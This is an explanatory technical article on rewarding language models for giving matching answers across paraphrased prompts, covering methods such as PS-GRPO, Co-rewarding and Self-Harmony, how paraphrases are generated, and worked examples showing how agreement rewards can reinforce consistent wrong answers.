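# Rewarding Language Models for Agreeing with Themselves Across Paraphrased Prompts, and the Risk to Accuracy

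## Why answers change with the wording, and what it means to reward agreement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give different answers to the same question when it is rephrased. Some developers now train against this by rewarding agreement. They give the model several wordings of a question, compare its answers, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make matching answers more likely. This saves money because nobody needs to know the correct answer, but it is risky because the model can be rewarded for giving the same false answer to every wording.

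*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. The larger version of BERT completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ..." with Amsterdam, the Dutch statesman's correct birthplace, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ..." with Madagascar. The two sentences are only loose paraphrases, but no reading of them allows both answers.

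Someone who asks once sees one of these answers and has no sign that the other exists. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) raise a fairness concern in *Same Question, Different Answers*. People phrase questions differently depending on their language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so a system that reacts to phrasing may serve some of them worse. To measure how often a model is right, developers need gold answers, which are reference answers that a dataset treats as correct, but nobody has written any for open-ended questions or new customer queries. Developers can still compare a model's answers with each other, using only the model and some rewordings.

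### Variation from sampling and variation from wording

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed this way is called the policy. Chat software usually samples from the distribution at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Rewording the prompt changes the distribution itself. The resulting differences persist at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of wording test at that setting.

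*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (Hamman et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from wording and how much from random sampling. Hamman and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, reworded questions that call for long answers, with the same background documents each time. A second model judged whether pairs of answers agreed. At temperature 0, with no random sampling, 62.3% of pairs were consistent. At temperature 1.0 the figure was 59.5%, so random sampling added little to the disagreement that wording had already caused. (At 2.0 it was 1.5%, but the output was close to noise.) Reinforcement learning deliberately samples at random to get different answers to compare, so a reward for agreement across wordings discourages variation from both wording and sampling.

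### Consistency is not accuracy

A paraphrase set is a group of differently worded versions of one question, all with the same correct answer. Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to the set agree in meaning. Accuracy is how often those answers are correct, according to gold answers or a judge model. Elazar and colleagues deliberately separated the two. For $n$ wordings, they compared all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers and calculated the share that matched, whether or not the answers were correct. Their examples from BERT cover all four combinations of consistency and accuracy.

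| Case | Fact asked for | Answers to three wordings | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| Consistent and wrong | Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| Inconsistent, some right | Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Inconsistent, all wrong | Developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |

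If we count matching pairs of answers, Microsoft, the wrong answer for the maker of Yahoo! Messenger, scores as well as Cardiff. In the Nissan row, a majority vote over the three answers picks Renault and discards the correct answer.

If a question has exactly one correct answer, a model that answers every wording correctly gives the same answer every time. But a model can also be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. Suppose a share $p$ of many wordings gets the right answer. Two wordings drawn at random then agree with a probability between roughly $p^2$, when every error is different, and $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, when every error is the same. At $p = 0.9$ that range is 0.81 to 0.82, so accuracy nearly determines consistency. At $p = 0$ the range is 0 to 1, so complete agreement alone doesn't show whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

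Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question. It was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate, while the larger BERT was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. BERT's answers still agreed somewhat more often on facts it got right under at least one wording. For those facts, 65.2% of answer pairs matched, compared with 48.1% for facts it got wrong under every wording.

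When a question has several good answers, a model can be inconsistent and still accurate. Asked in three ways which country borders Albania, BERT answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo, and both Greece and Kosovo are correct. Hamman and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a bank's assistant may give different instructions to a customer who asks how to close a savings account and one who asks how to shut it down. Both sets of instructions could work. An assistant could also give every customer the same generic reply and help none of them. Open-ended questions also require a choice about what counts as the same answer. Lexical consistency compares the words of two answers, while information consistency compares their content. When Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, wrote long answers from identical documents, they scored 15.1% on word overlap and 74.2% on content.

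### How much models vary today

None of the models measured in this part was trained with an agreement reward. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, at temperature 0, using paraphrases that had passed automatic checks for equal meaning. Average accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA dataset in their original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable, as shown by the gap between the share answered correctly in every wording and the share answered correctly in at least one. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, ran a similar test at IBM on eight open models and found a more extreme result for Microsoft's Phi-4 on school mathematics.

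| Model and questions | Original wording | Every wording | At least one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 25.0% | 49.2% | Faghih and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% | Faghih and colleagues |
| Qwen-3 32B with step-by-step reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 69.8% | 87.6% | Faghih and colleagues |
| Phi-4, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | Thakur and colleagues |

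The Phi-4 row needs careful interpretation. Thakur and colleagues used about 20 rewordings per problem across their benchmarks, which makes getting every wording right a severe test. A model that got each of 20 wordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. Their rewordings also go beyond what most people would call paraphrase. Some address the reader as an artist or a chef. The most damaging kind breaks a problem into a string of smaller questions, and it made the models lose 48.9% of the answers they had otherwise got right, compared with 11.7% for extra white space. In one case Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, 188 mm, under three rewordings, but replied that it had insufficient information when given the string of questions. Language models did the checking and the grading, and no people reviewed a sample of their work.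 Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their paraphrase pairs, and they agreed with the automatic verdict in 92 to 98% of cases. The numbers from Faghih and colleagues are the safer guide to ordinary rephrasing.

Those numbers probably understate the disagreement. On factual questions, the graders sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreeing. In mathematics, the smallest Qwen-3 model's answers to two random wordings of a GSM8K problem differed in correctness with probability 0.23, but were different numbers with probability 0.42.

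A stable average score can hide how much results on individual questions depend on wording. Another small Qwen-3 model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when the majority verdict over the paraphrases decided each question. The two verdicts differed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Larger models tend to answer more consistently across wordings. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question varied over three wordings. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation was about 0.22 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 0.11 for the 70-billion version and 0.10 for the 405-billion version. The first figure is biased upward because Choi kept only questions that the smallest model had answered inconsistently. Step-by-step reasoning helps less reliably. With it, the share of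 questions on which Qwen-3 32B's original verdict differed from the majority fell from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for the frontier systems of late 2026 may well be lower.

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a document collection and then write an answer from what they find. In these systems, a new wording can change both which documents are retrieved and how the model answers from them. Hamman and colleagues separated the two effects by running Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with each wording retrieving its own documents and once with every wording given the documents retrieved for the original question. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 77.8% of answer pairs agreed in content in the first run and 88.5% in the second. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several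 steps, the figures were 48.2% and 69.7%. Retrieval thus accounted for roughly two fifths to a half of the disagreement, and the model's own sensitivity to wording accounted for the rest. Retrieval mattered more when the wordings fetched different documents. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, fixing the documents raised agreement by 25.5 points where the wordings had retrieved mostly different material and by 4.3 points where they had retrieved mostly the same.

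### Turning agreement into a training signal

Most of the work on agreement rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project. For each question the training program samples a group of answers from the policy; each sampled answer is a rollout. A reward function gives every rollout a number. The program then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

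$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage depends only on how the rollout's reward compares with the others in its group, so a reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage if the others scored 0.2 and a negative one if they scored 0.9.

In an invented group of four rollouts on Pauw's birthplace, three answer Rotterdam and one answers Amsterdam, which is correct. If the program has the gold answer, it can give Amsterdam a reward of 1 and Rotterdam 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so Amsterdam gets an advantage of +1.73 and each Rotterdam −0.58. An agreement reward could instead be the share of the other three rollouts that match, which gives each Rotterdam 0.67 and Amsterdam 0. The mean is then 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, so each Rotterdam gets an advantage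 of +0.58 and Amsterdam −1.73, the same sizes as before with the signs reversed. If three rollouts had said Amsterdam and one Rotterdam, the two rewards would have produced identical advantages. If all four had said Rotterdam, every agreement reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and training on this group would not have corrected the error.

Two brakes limit how far an update goes. Written with the advantage, the quantity that GRPO tries to raise for each token (a word or word fragment) is

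$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the program sampled the rollout. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, raising a well-rewarded token's probability more than 20% above its value at sampling doesn't improve the objective further until the program samples new rollouts. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution $\pi_\theta$ away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before training.

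According to Hamman and colleagues, developers who reward models for matching gold answers have cut the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.04 in the original method to 0.001, and some have dropped the penalty. They attribute this to the fixed rule for correctness, which leaves the policy little to exploit. Label-free training lacks that protection because its reward uses no gold answers, and Hamman and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.05 for long answers.

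The divergence penalty protects fairly well against bizarre output but only weakly against a mistake the reference model already makes often. If the policy moves all its probability onto one answer to which the reference model gave probability $q$, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$. For an answer the reference model already gave three times in four, the divergence is 0.29, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is about 0.014. For a string with a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty is about 0.69.

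### From measuring agreement to paying for it

Training models to agree with themselves predates the use of reinforcement learning for it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT to bring its answer distributions for different wordings of the same fact closer together, alongside its usual fill-in-the-blank training. They trained it on three types of fact and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they removed the fill-in-the-blank training and left agreement as the only goal, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. Choi found a smaller loss of accuracy in 2025 after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on worked examples that included a check against a paraphrase. On mathematics, the model's answers varied less with the wording, but its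 accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Two other models in that experiment gained accuracy.

A separate line of work began in 2022, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency decoding, which samples several chains of reasoning for one prompt and returns the final answer that most of them reach. It doesn't change the model, but every use takes several times as much computation. The method is based on the assumption that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. Test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method, uses this majority vote to train the model. The winning answer becomes a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct because the model's own rollouts favour it, and rollouts that match it earn the reward.

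A vote on a single wording can fail when that wording misleads the model, because most of the rollouts may then go wrong together. Agreement rewards across paraphrases are meant to avoid this by using other wordings. PS-GRPO rewards answers for resembling those given to other paraphrases, while Co-rewarding and Self-Harmony take the vote on a different wording. Hamman and colleagues base their version on the hope that a made-up answer is unlikely to recur under different phrasings and with different documents. However, wrong answers can recur across phrasings, as when BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings.

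## How the paraphrases are made, and what faulty ones do to the reward

Question-answering datasets rarely include several wordings of each question, so developers who want to reward agreement across wordings have a language model write them. A useful paraphrase keeps the correct answer the same but changes the wording enough that a mistake caused by the original wording might not recur. If a paraphrase changes the correct answer, a model that answers both versions correctly loses reward because its answers differ. If a paraphrase barely changes the wording, a model that gets the original question wrong will probably repeat its mistake and earn reward for it.

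### Who writes the paraphrases

For PS-GRPO, Hamman and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write six paraphrases of each question before training began. They then trained much smaller models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also prepared one rephrased version of each question in advance. A rephrased mathematics problem could have a new background story or format as long as the mathematics stayed the same. They concede that the resulting pseudo-labels may depend on the quality of the rephrasing.

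*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-rewarding used Qwen3-32B as its rewriter. The paper's comparison of the two methods replaced Qwen3-32B with rewriters the same size as the model in training, so its scores for Co-rewarding may understate that method's performance. The Self-Harmony method needs no outside rewriter. The model in training also acts as the Reframer, rewriting each problem and then solving its own version, but this means that a weak model's answers are checked using weak paraphrases.

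### A paraphrase that changes the question

In early experiments, Hamman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B only the question to paraphrase. It turned a question about a person's nationality, whose gold answer was "American", into one about the person's ethnic background. The researchers then added the gold answer to the prompt and required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer.

They measured the difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from more than one document. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the gold answer to 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with access to the gold answer, and 27.4% of those written without it. Because the same model answered each time, the loss of about a quarter of its correct answers came from the faulty paraphrases. A looser measure, which accepts any output containing the gold answer, also fell, from 42.4%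 to 35.4%, so formatting alone doesn't explain the loss.

An invented example shows how such a paraphrase affects training. Suppose five wordings ask about nationality, and every rollout answers "American". The sixth asks about ethnic background, and three of its four rollouts correctly answer "Irish" while one answers "American". PS-GRPO rewards a rollout for resembling the answers to the other wordings, so on the sixth wording "American" earns 1 and "Irish" earns 0. The advantages are +1.73 for "American" and −0.58 for "Irish", so the update makes the model more likely to answer a question about ethnic background with a nationality. Adding a reward for matching the gold answer would not help, because the dataset's gold answer for all six wordings is "American". Training on the other five wordings does no harm, because their rollouts all earn the same reward and so have zero advantage.

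Co-rewarding compares only two wordings, so one bad paraphrase does more harm. It uses the majority answer to the rephrased question as the pseudo-label for the original. If the rephrasing changed the answer, correct rollouts on the original question get no reward, and training makes any rollout that matches the wrong label more likely.

Showing the gold answer to the paraphraser largely solves this problem, but the pipeline then needs some labels. Hamman and colleagues write that retraining PS-GRPO for new kinds of question requires only the new questions and their paraphrases, with no annotation, but their own HotpotQA test suggests that this isn't true for short factual questions. Their paraphrasing prompt for such questions contained the gold answers even when they trained on TriviaQA with agreement as the only reward.

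For questions that call for long answers, they left out the gold answer and report that the problem does not arise. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, as scored by a judge model, was 2.7 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals for ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) and 2.2 points lower for Natural Questions. These losses are small, but they may miss some faulty paraphrases, because a judge of open-ended answers may accept an answer to a slightly different question.

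### When the model in training rewrites its own questions

The Reframer's prompt offers eight strategies, including turning an abstract problem into a story, moving it from mathematics to programming, and adding irrelevant details. The prompt forbids copying five or more consecutive words and requires the logic, numbers and final answer to match the original. One successful rewrite turned a problem about the speed of a whirligig into one about classes in a computer program. Few people would call that a paraphrase, but an agreement reward only requires the correct answer to stay the same.

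To save computation, the model rewrites the problem and solves it in a single output. The original problem is still in the prompt while the model solves the rewrite, so it can solve the original and give that result as the rewrite's answer. Answers produced this way are a less independent check than answers the model gives when shown the rewrite alone.

The reward for this combined output is

$$R = (1 - w_f P_{\text{format}})\,(1 - w_d P_{\text{div}})\;\mathbb{I}[y' = y^\star]$$

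Here $y'$ is the output's final answer and $y^\star$ is the pseudo-label, which Self-Harmony chooses by favouring answers that are common under both wordings. The last factor is 1 if $y'$ and $y^\star$ match and 0 otherwise, so a good rewrite with the wrong answer gets no reward. $P_{\text{format}}$ penalizes departures from the required layout. The diversity term, $P_{\text{div}}$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the probability distributions of answers to the original and rewritten problems are. Both weights are usually 0.1.

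The diversity term seems to work against its stated purpose. Wang and colleagues want it to favour rewrites that differ meaningfully from the original, and an appendix describes it as rewarding divergence. But the formula subtracts the divergence, so a word-for-word copy that produces the same answers receives no penalty. If the sign were reversed, the term would favour rewrites that change the model's answers, which a rewrite can easily do by changing the meaning. With either sign, the term compares only answers and doesn't measure how much the wording has changed.

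They also trained models with one term removed and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Full reward | Without diversity term | Without format term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.50% | 78.20% | 78.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.80% | 78.90% | 77.46% |

On 500 problems, the differences for the smaller model amount to fewer than two problems. Without the diversity term, the larger model solved between four and five fewer problems. Only the format term's effect on the larger model, about twelve problems, is large enough to suggest that the term matters.

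To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, Wang and colleagues had the trained Reframer rewrite 200 problems from GSM8K and gave both versions to two stronger models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the originals to 87.3% on the rewrites, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 99.2% to 87.9%. Each model gave the same answer to both versions about 89% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the rewrites are equivalent. But both models solved nearly all the originals, so roughly one rewrite in nine either changed the answer or made an easy problem much harder. In one failure shown in the paper, the original asks for the minimum of $(a+b+c+d)(\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d)$ over positive numbers, which is 16. The rewrite asks for the minimum of $S(\frac1S)$, which is always 1.

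They argue that Self-Harmony tolerates such noise. In a further test, they paired each model with separate Reframers of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, treating size as a stand-in for paraphrase quality. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 84.0% before training to 96.5% with the smallest Reframer and 98.4% with the largest. But they ran this test only on problems where more than half of the rollouts already agreed on the correct answer. On such problems, Qwen3-4B reached 98.9% when trained on majority votes over the original wording alone. Poor paraphrases evidently don't make the model lose answers it already gets right, but the test could not show whether they help expose wrong ones.

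### Near-copies, and the pull between meaning and variety

The Reframer also produced near-copies, including one geometry problem that it returned word for word. A near-copy adds no independent check, so training on it amounts to a majority vote on a single wording. Suppose the original wording leads most rollouts to a wrong answer on one question in five. If a second wording had the same error rate but independent errors, both majority answers would be wrong on only one question in 25. With a copy, both would be wrong on one in five, always with the same wrong answer.

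Avoiding near-copies makes paraphrases more likely to change the meaning, at least when a small model writes them. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how varied paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions were and whether they kept the original meaning. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. The diversity score, based on word overlap and numerical representations of sentence meaning, was higher when the paraphrases differed more from each other.

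| Paraphraser | Meaning kept | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Hallucination-R1 (3B) | 87.5% | 0.93 |

Qwen3-4B kept the meaning but often barely changed the wording, while Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording but changed the meaning more than a third of the time. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, did well on both measures. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own paraphrases, but Qwen2.5-32B scored almost the same. A developer who can run a large paraphraser can therefore avoid most of the problem. The paraphrases are odder than ordinary ones because the prompt asked for confusing styles such as double negatives and archaic language.

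Hallucination-R1 is an attempt to get the same quality from a small model. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in two stages. In both, a paraphrase that the judge rejected earned no reward. The first stage rewarded accepted paraphrases for differing from the others in their group, and raised the share that kept the meaning to 80.4%. The second added a reward for paraphrases that made a question-answering model get a question wrong when it had answered the original correctly. This produced the scores in the table, but it also favours any change of meaning that the judge misses. When graduate students checked the paraphrases of 100 questions, they accepted 83%.

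The choice of paraphraser also affects how consistent a model appears. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on up to eight paraphrases per question from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, after discarding those that the judge rejected. The model answered every paraphrase correctly for 10.8% of questions when it wrote the paraphrases itself, 6.1% when Hallucination-R1 wrote them, and 5.7% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Paraphrases that barely change the wording would inflate an agreement reward in the same way, because the model would earn it without becoming more consistent across larger changes in wording.

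Varied paraphrases can be good training material when paired with gold answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of other SimpleQuestions items, each with its gold answer, raised the share of questions it answered correctly in every Hallucination-R1 paraphrase from 6.1% to 16.9%, and its average accuracy across the paraphrases from 21.2% to 26.4%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the gain came from more consistent answers, not new knowledge. The result doesn't show that agreement can replace the gold answers.

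### Prompts that differ by who is asking

In the nationality example, the fault was clear because the two questions had different correct answers. Equivalence is harder to judge when two prompts differ only in a personal attribute. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, treat prompts that differ only in the user's gender as equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one ends with "I am a boy" and the other with "I am a girl". They used pairs like this to train a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give men and women similarly informative answers.

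There are good reasons to want the same answer in many such cases. Every employee should hear the same company policy, and every customer the same warranty terms. Job advice that varies with gender may be unlawful discrimination. But Prabhune and colleagues also accept that medical advice may depend on age or pregnancy, and that users may ask for advice suited to their religion. They propose that answers vary only when the prompt contains an explicit, legitimate reason.

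That rule doesn't settle their own example. A user who writes "I am a girl" has stated her gender explicitly, and some scholarships are open only to women, so an answer that mentions one could be better for her and useless to the boy. In another of their test questions, a 58-year-old woman planning her retirement asks what to invest in. Whether gender should affect that advice depends on facts about pensions and life expectancy, and people may also disagree about what is fair. Before training, someone has to decide which differences are justified, because a reward that compared the content of the two answers would penalize them all.

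Prabhune and colleagues' reward avoids that problem only because it ignores content. It compares the Shannon entropy of the two answers, which measures how varied their words are. A model could recommend engineering to every man and nursing to every woman and still earn the full stability reward if the two answers used equally varied words. On job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for male prompts and 4.62 for female prompts before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and equal entropies don't mean that men and women received the same recommendations.

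## Rewarding answers for resembling answers to other wordings

Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO) rewards an answer for resembling the answers that the same model gives to other wordings of the question. Hamman and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025 and revised their paper in November 2026. Prabhune and colleagues proposed a reward in December 2025 that also compares answers across prompts, but only by how varied their vocabulary is. The program's measure of similarity largely determines which errors earn a reward.

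### How PS-GRPO computes the reward

For each of a question's $n$ paraphrases, the program samples $g$ rollouts from the policy. It compares each rollout with every rollout for the other paraphrases, and the average similarity is the reward. If $o_{ij}$ is rollout $j$ for paraphrase $i$, its reward is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,g}\sum_{u \neq i}\;\sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},\, o_{um})$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ returns a number up to 1, where 1 means the two answers are identical. The sum leaves out rollouts for the same paraphrase, so an answer that appears under only one wording earns little or nothing, however often it appears there.

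The program then computes advantages separately for each paraphrase, using the mean and standard deviation of that paraphrase's $g$ rewards. A rollout's reward depends on the answers to other wordings, but its advantage compares that reward only with the rewards of answers to the same wording.

If gold answers are available, developers can add a second term:

$$R_{ij} = \alpha\, r_{ij} + \gamma\, \mathrm{acc}(o_{ij},\, y_{\text{gold}})$$

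For short answers, Hamman and colleagues set both weights to 1 and measured $\mathrm{acc}$ with token F1, which gives partial credit for word overlap with the gold answer. For long answers, they set $\gamma$ to 0, so training needed no labels. They sampled four rollouts for each of the six paraphrases and capped them at 16 tokens for short answers and 64 for long ones, so even the long answers in training had only a few sentences.

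### The same arithmetic with a right and a wrong majority

Suppose the program samples two answers to each of three wordings of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra. The similarity between two answers is 1 if they match exactly and 0 otherwise.

| Wording | Rollout | Matches among the four rollouts for other wordings | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
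| First | Canberra | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| First | Sydney | 3 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Second | Sydney | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | Sydney | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | Canberra | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Third | Sydney | 3 | 0.75 | +1 |

Training makes the wrong answer, Sydney, more likely under the first and third wordings, which were evenly split between Canberra and Sydney. The misleading second wording causes this shift, though it gets no update itself because its two rollouts earned the same reward. Without it, the first and third wordings would each have had one Canberra and one Sydney to compare with, every reward would have been 0.5, and training would have changed nothing.

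If we swap the two names, every number in the table stays the same. Canberra now has the advantage of +1, and a wording that reliably produces the correct answer improves the answers to two that don't.

Adding a reward for matching the gold answer, weighted equally with the agreement reward, reverses the bad case. Under the first wording, Canberra would receive 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and Sydney 0.75 + 0 = 0.75, so the advantages would be +1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney. The exception is when every rollout for the other wordings gives Sydney as the answer. Canberra then receives 0 + 1 = 1 and Sydney 1 + 0 = 1, so the correct answer gets no encouragement.

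PS-GRPO also can't correct a disagreement between wordings if the model never varies its answer to any one wording. If it answers only Canberra to the first two wordings and only Sydney to the third, all rollouts for a given wording earn the same reward, and every advantage is zero. Adding the gold answer doesn't help, because the third wording has no correct rollout to reinforce. Training therefore depends on random sampling within each wording, which Hamman and colleagues did at temperature 1.0.

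### What the comparisons cost

Six paraphrases with four rollouts each give 24 rollouts. Each is compared with the 20 rollouts for other wordings, which makes 480 comparisons per question. Each pair is counted twice because BLEU, the similarity function that Hamman and colleagues use by default, can give a different score in each direction. For $n$ paraphrases with $g$ rollouts each, the total is $n(n-1)g^2$, which grows quickly as either number increases.

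To reduce the number of comparisons, the program picks $\kappa$ of the other paraphrases at random and compares the rollout with $s$ rollouts from each. Hamman and colleagues chose $\kappa = 3$ and $s = 1$, so there are three comparisons per rollout and 72 per question.

The smaller sample gives the right reward on average, but with more noise. Suppose 60% of the rollouts for other wordings give one answer and 40% give another. If the program draws three comparisons separately for each rollout, it will score the minority answer above the majority answer about 18% of the time. These errors should mostly average out over many updates.

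Hamman and colleagues tested several sample sizes by training Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions without gold answers. They then used a judge model to measure how often each trained model's answers to different wordings of a question agreed in content when all wordings came with the same documents.

| Comparisons per rollout | Answer pairs that agreed | GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.2% | – |
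| 1 | 70.8% | 441 W |
| 2 | 74.0% | 457 W |
| 3 (default) | 75.5% | 459 W |
| 5 | 73.0% | 462 W |
| 25 | 76.2% | 492 W |

Three comparisons were enough for almost all of the improvement. The dip at five suggests that differences of two or three points may be noise. The judge scored the trained models' accuracy between 59% and 63%, compared with 61% before training. The power figures don't show total energy use, which also depends on how long a run takes.

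### Comparing words

BLEU was originally a measure of translation quality. It measures how much of a candidate text also occurs in a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\!\big(1,\ e^{\,1-d/c}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{N} p_k\Big)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the candidate's runs of $k$ consecutive words that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The first factor is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the candidate's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $d$. BLEU-1 uses only single words, BLEU-2 adds pairs, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four words. In PS-GRPO, the reference is another rollout.

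For one-word answers, BLEU-1 is the same as exact match, and the Canberra example applies unchanged. Full sentences are harder to compare. The table below scores two sentences against "The capital of Australia is Canberra". It includes ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Similarity function | "Canberra is the capital" | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
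|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

The first sentence agrees with the reference and the second contradicts it, but all the partial measures give the second a higher score because it shares five words with the reference and differs only in a name. BLEU-1 also ignores word order, so "buy bonds not shares" and "buy shares not bonds" get a perfect score of 1. Hamman and colleagues criticize ordinary fine-tuning for penalizing a correct date in a different format, but BLEU-1 does this too. It gives "16 November 2025" a score of 0.67 against "November 16th, 2025", the same score "17 November 2025" gets against "16 November 2025".

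Rewarding only exact matches avoids giving credit for contradictions, but two long answers almost never match word for word, so nearly every reward and nearly every advantage is zero.

Hamman and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on ELI5 with each function in turn to see which works best. A judge model scored accuracy and agreement in content.

| Reward | Accuracy | Agreement, each wording with its own documents | Agreement, same documents |
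|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38% | 35.3% | 62.3% |
| BLEU-1 | 54% | 38.2% | 69.8% |
| BLEU-2 | 58% | 42.0% | 67.5% |
| BLEU-3 | 49% | 36.3% | 66.0% |
| BLEU-4 | 50% | 36.2% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 46% | 35.2% | 65.2% |
| Exact match | 49% | 37.7% | 66.2% |

They conclude that BLEU-2 gives the best consistency and accuracy, although BLEU-1 did better when all wordings had the same documents. They attribute the stricter functions' worse results to penalizing valid rephrasing. The invented sentences above are consistent with this, since the rephrased answer scores 0.61 under BLEU-1 but 0 under BLEU-4.

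The exact-match reward is almost always zero, so it should hardly change the model, yet accuracy rose by 11 points and agreement on the same documents by about four. Sampling the untrained model at temperature 0.5 instead of 0 had a similar effect, giving 52% accuracy, 37.7% agreement with separate documents and 65.3% with the same ones. Some of the improvement in every row may therefore have little to do with agreement. BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 still beat exact match, but by much less than they beat the untrained model.

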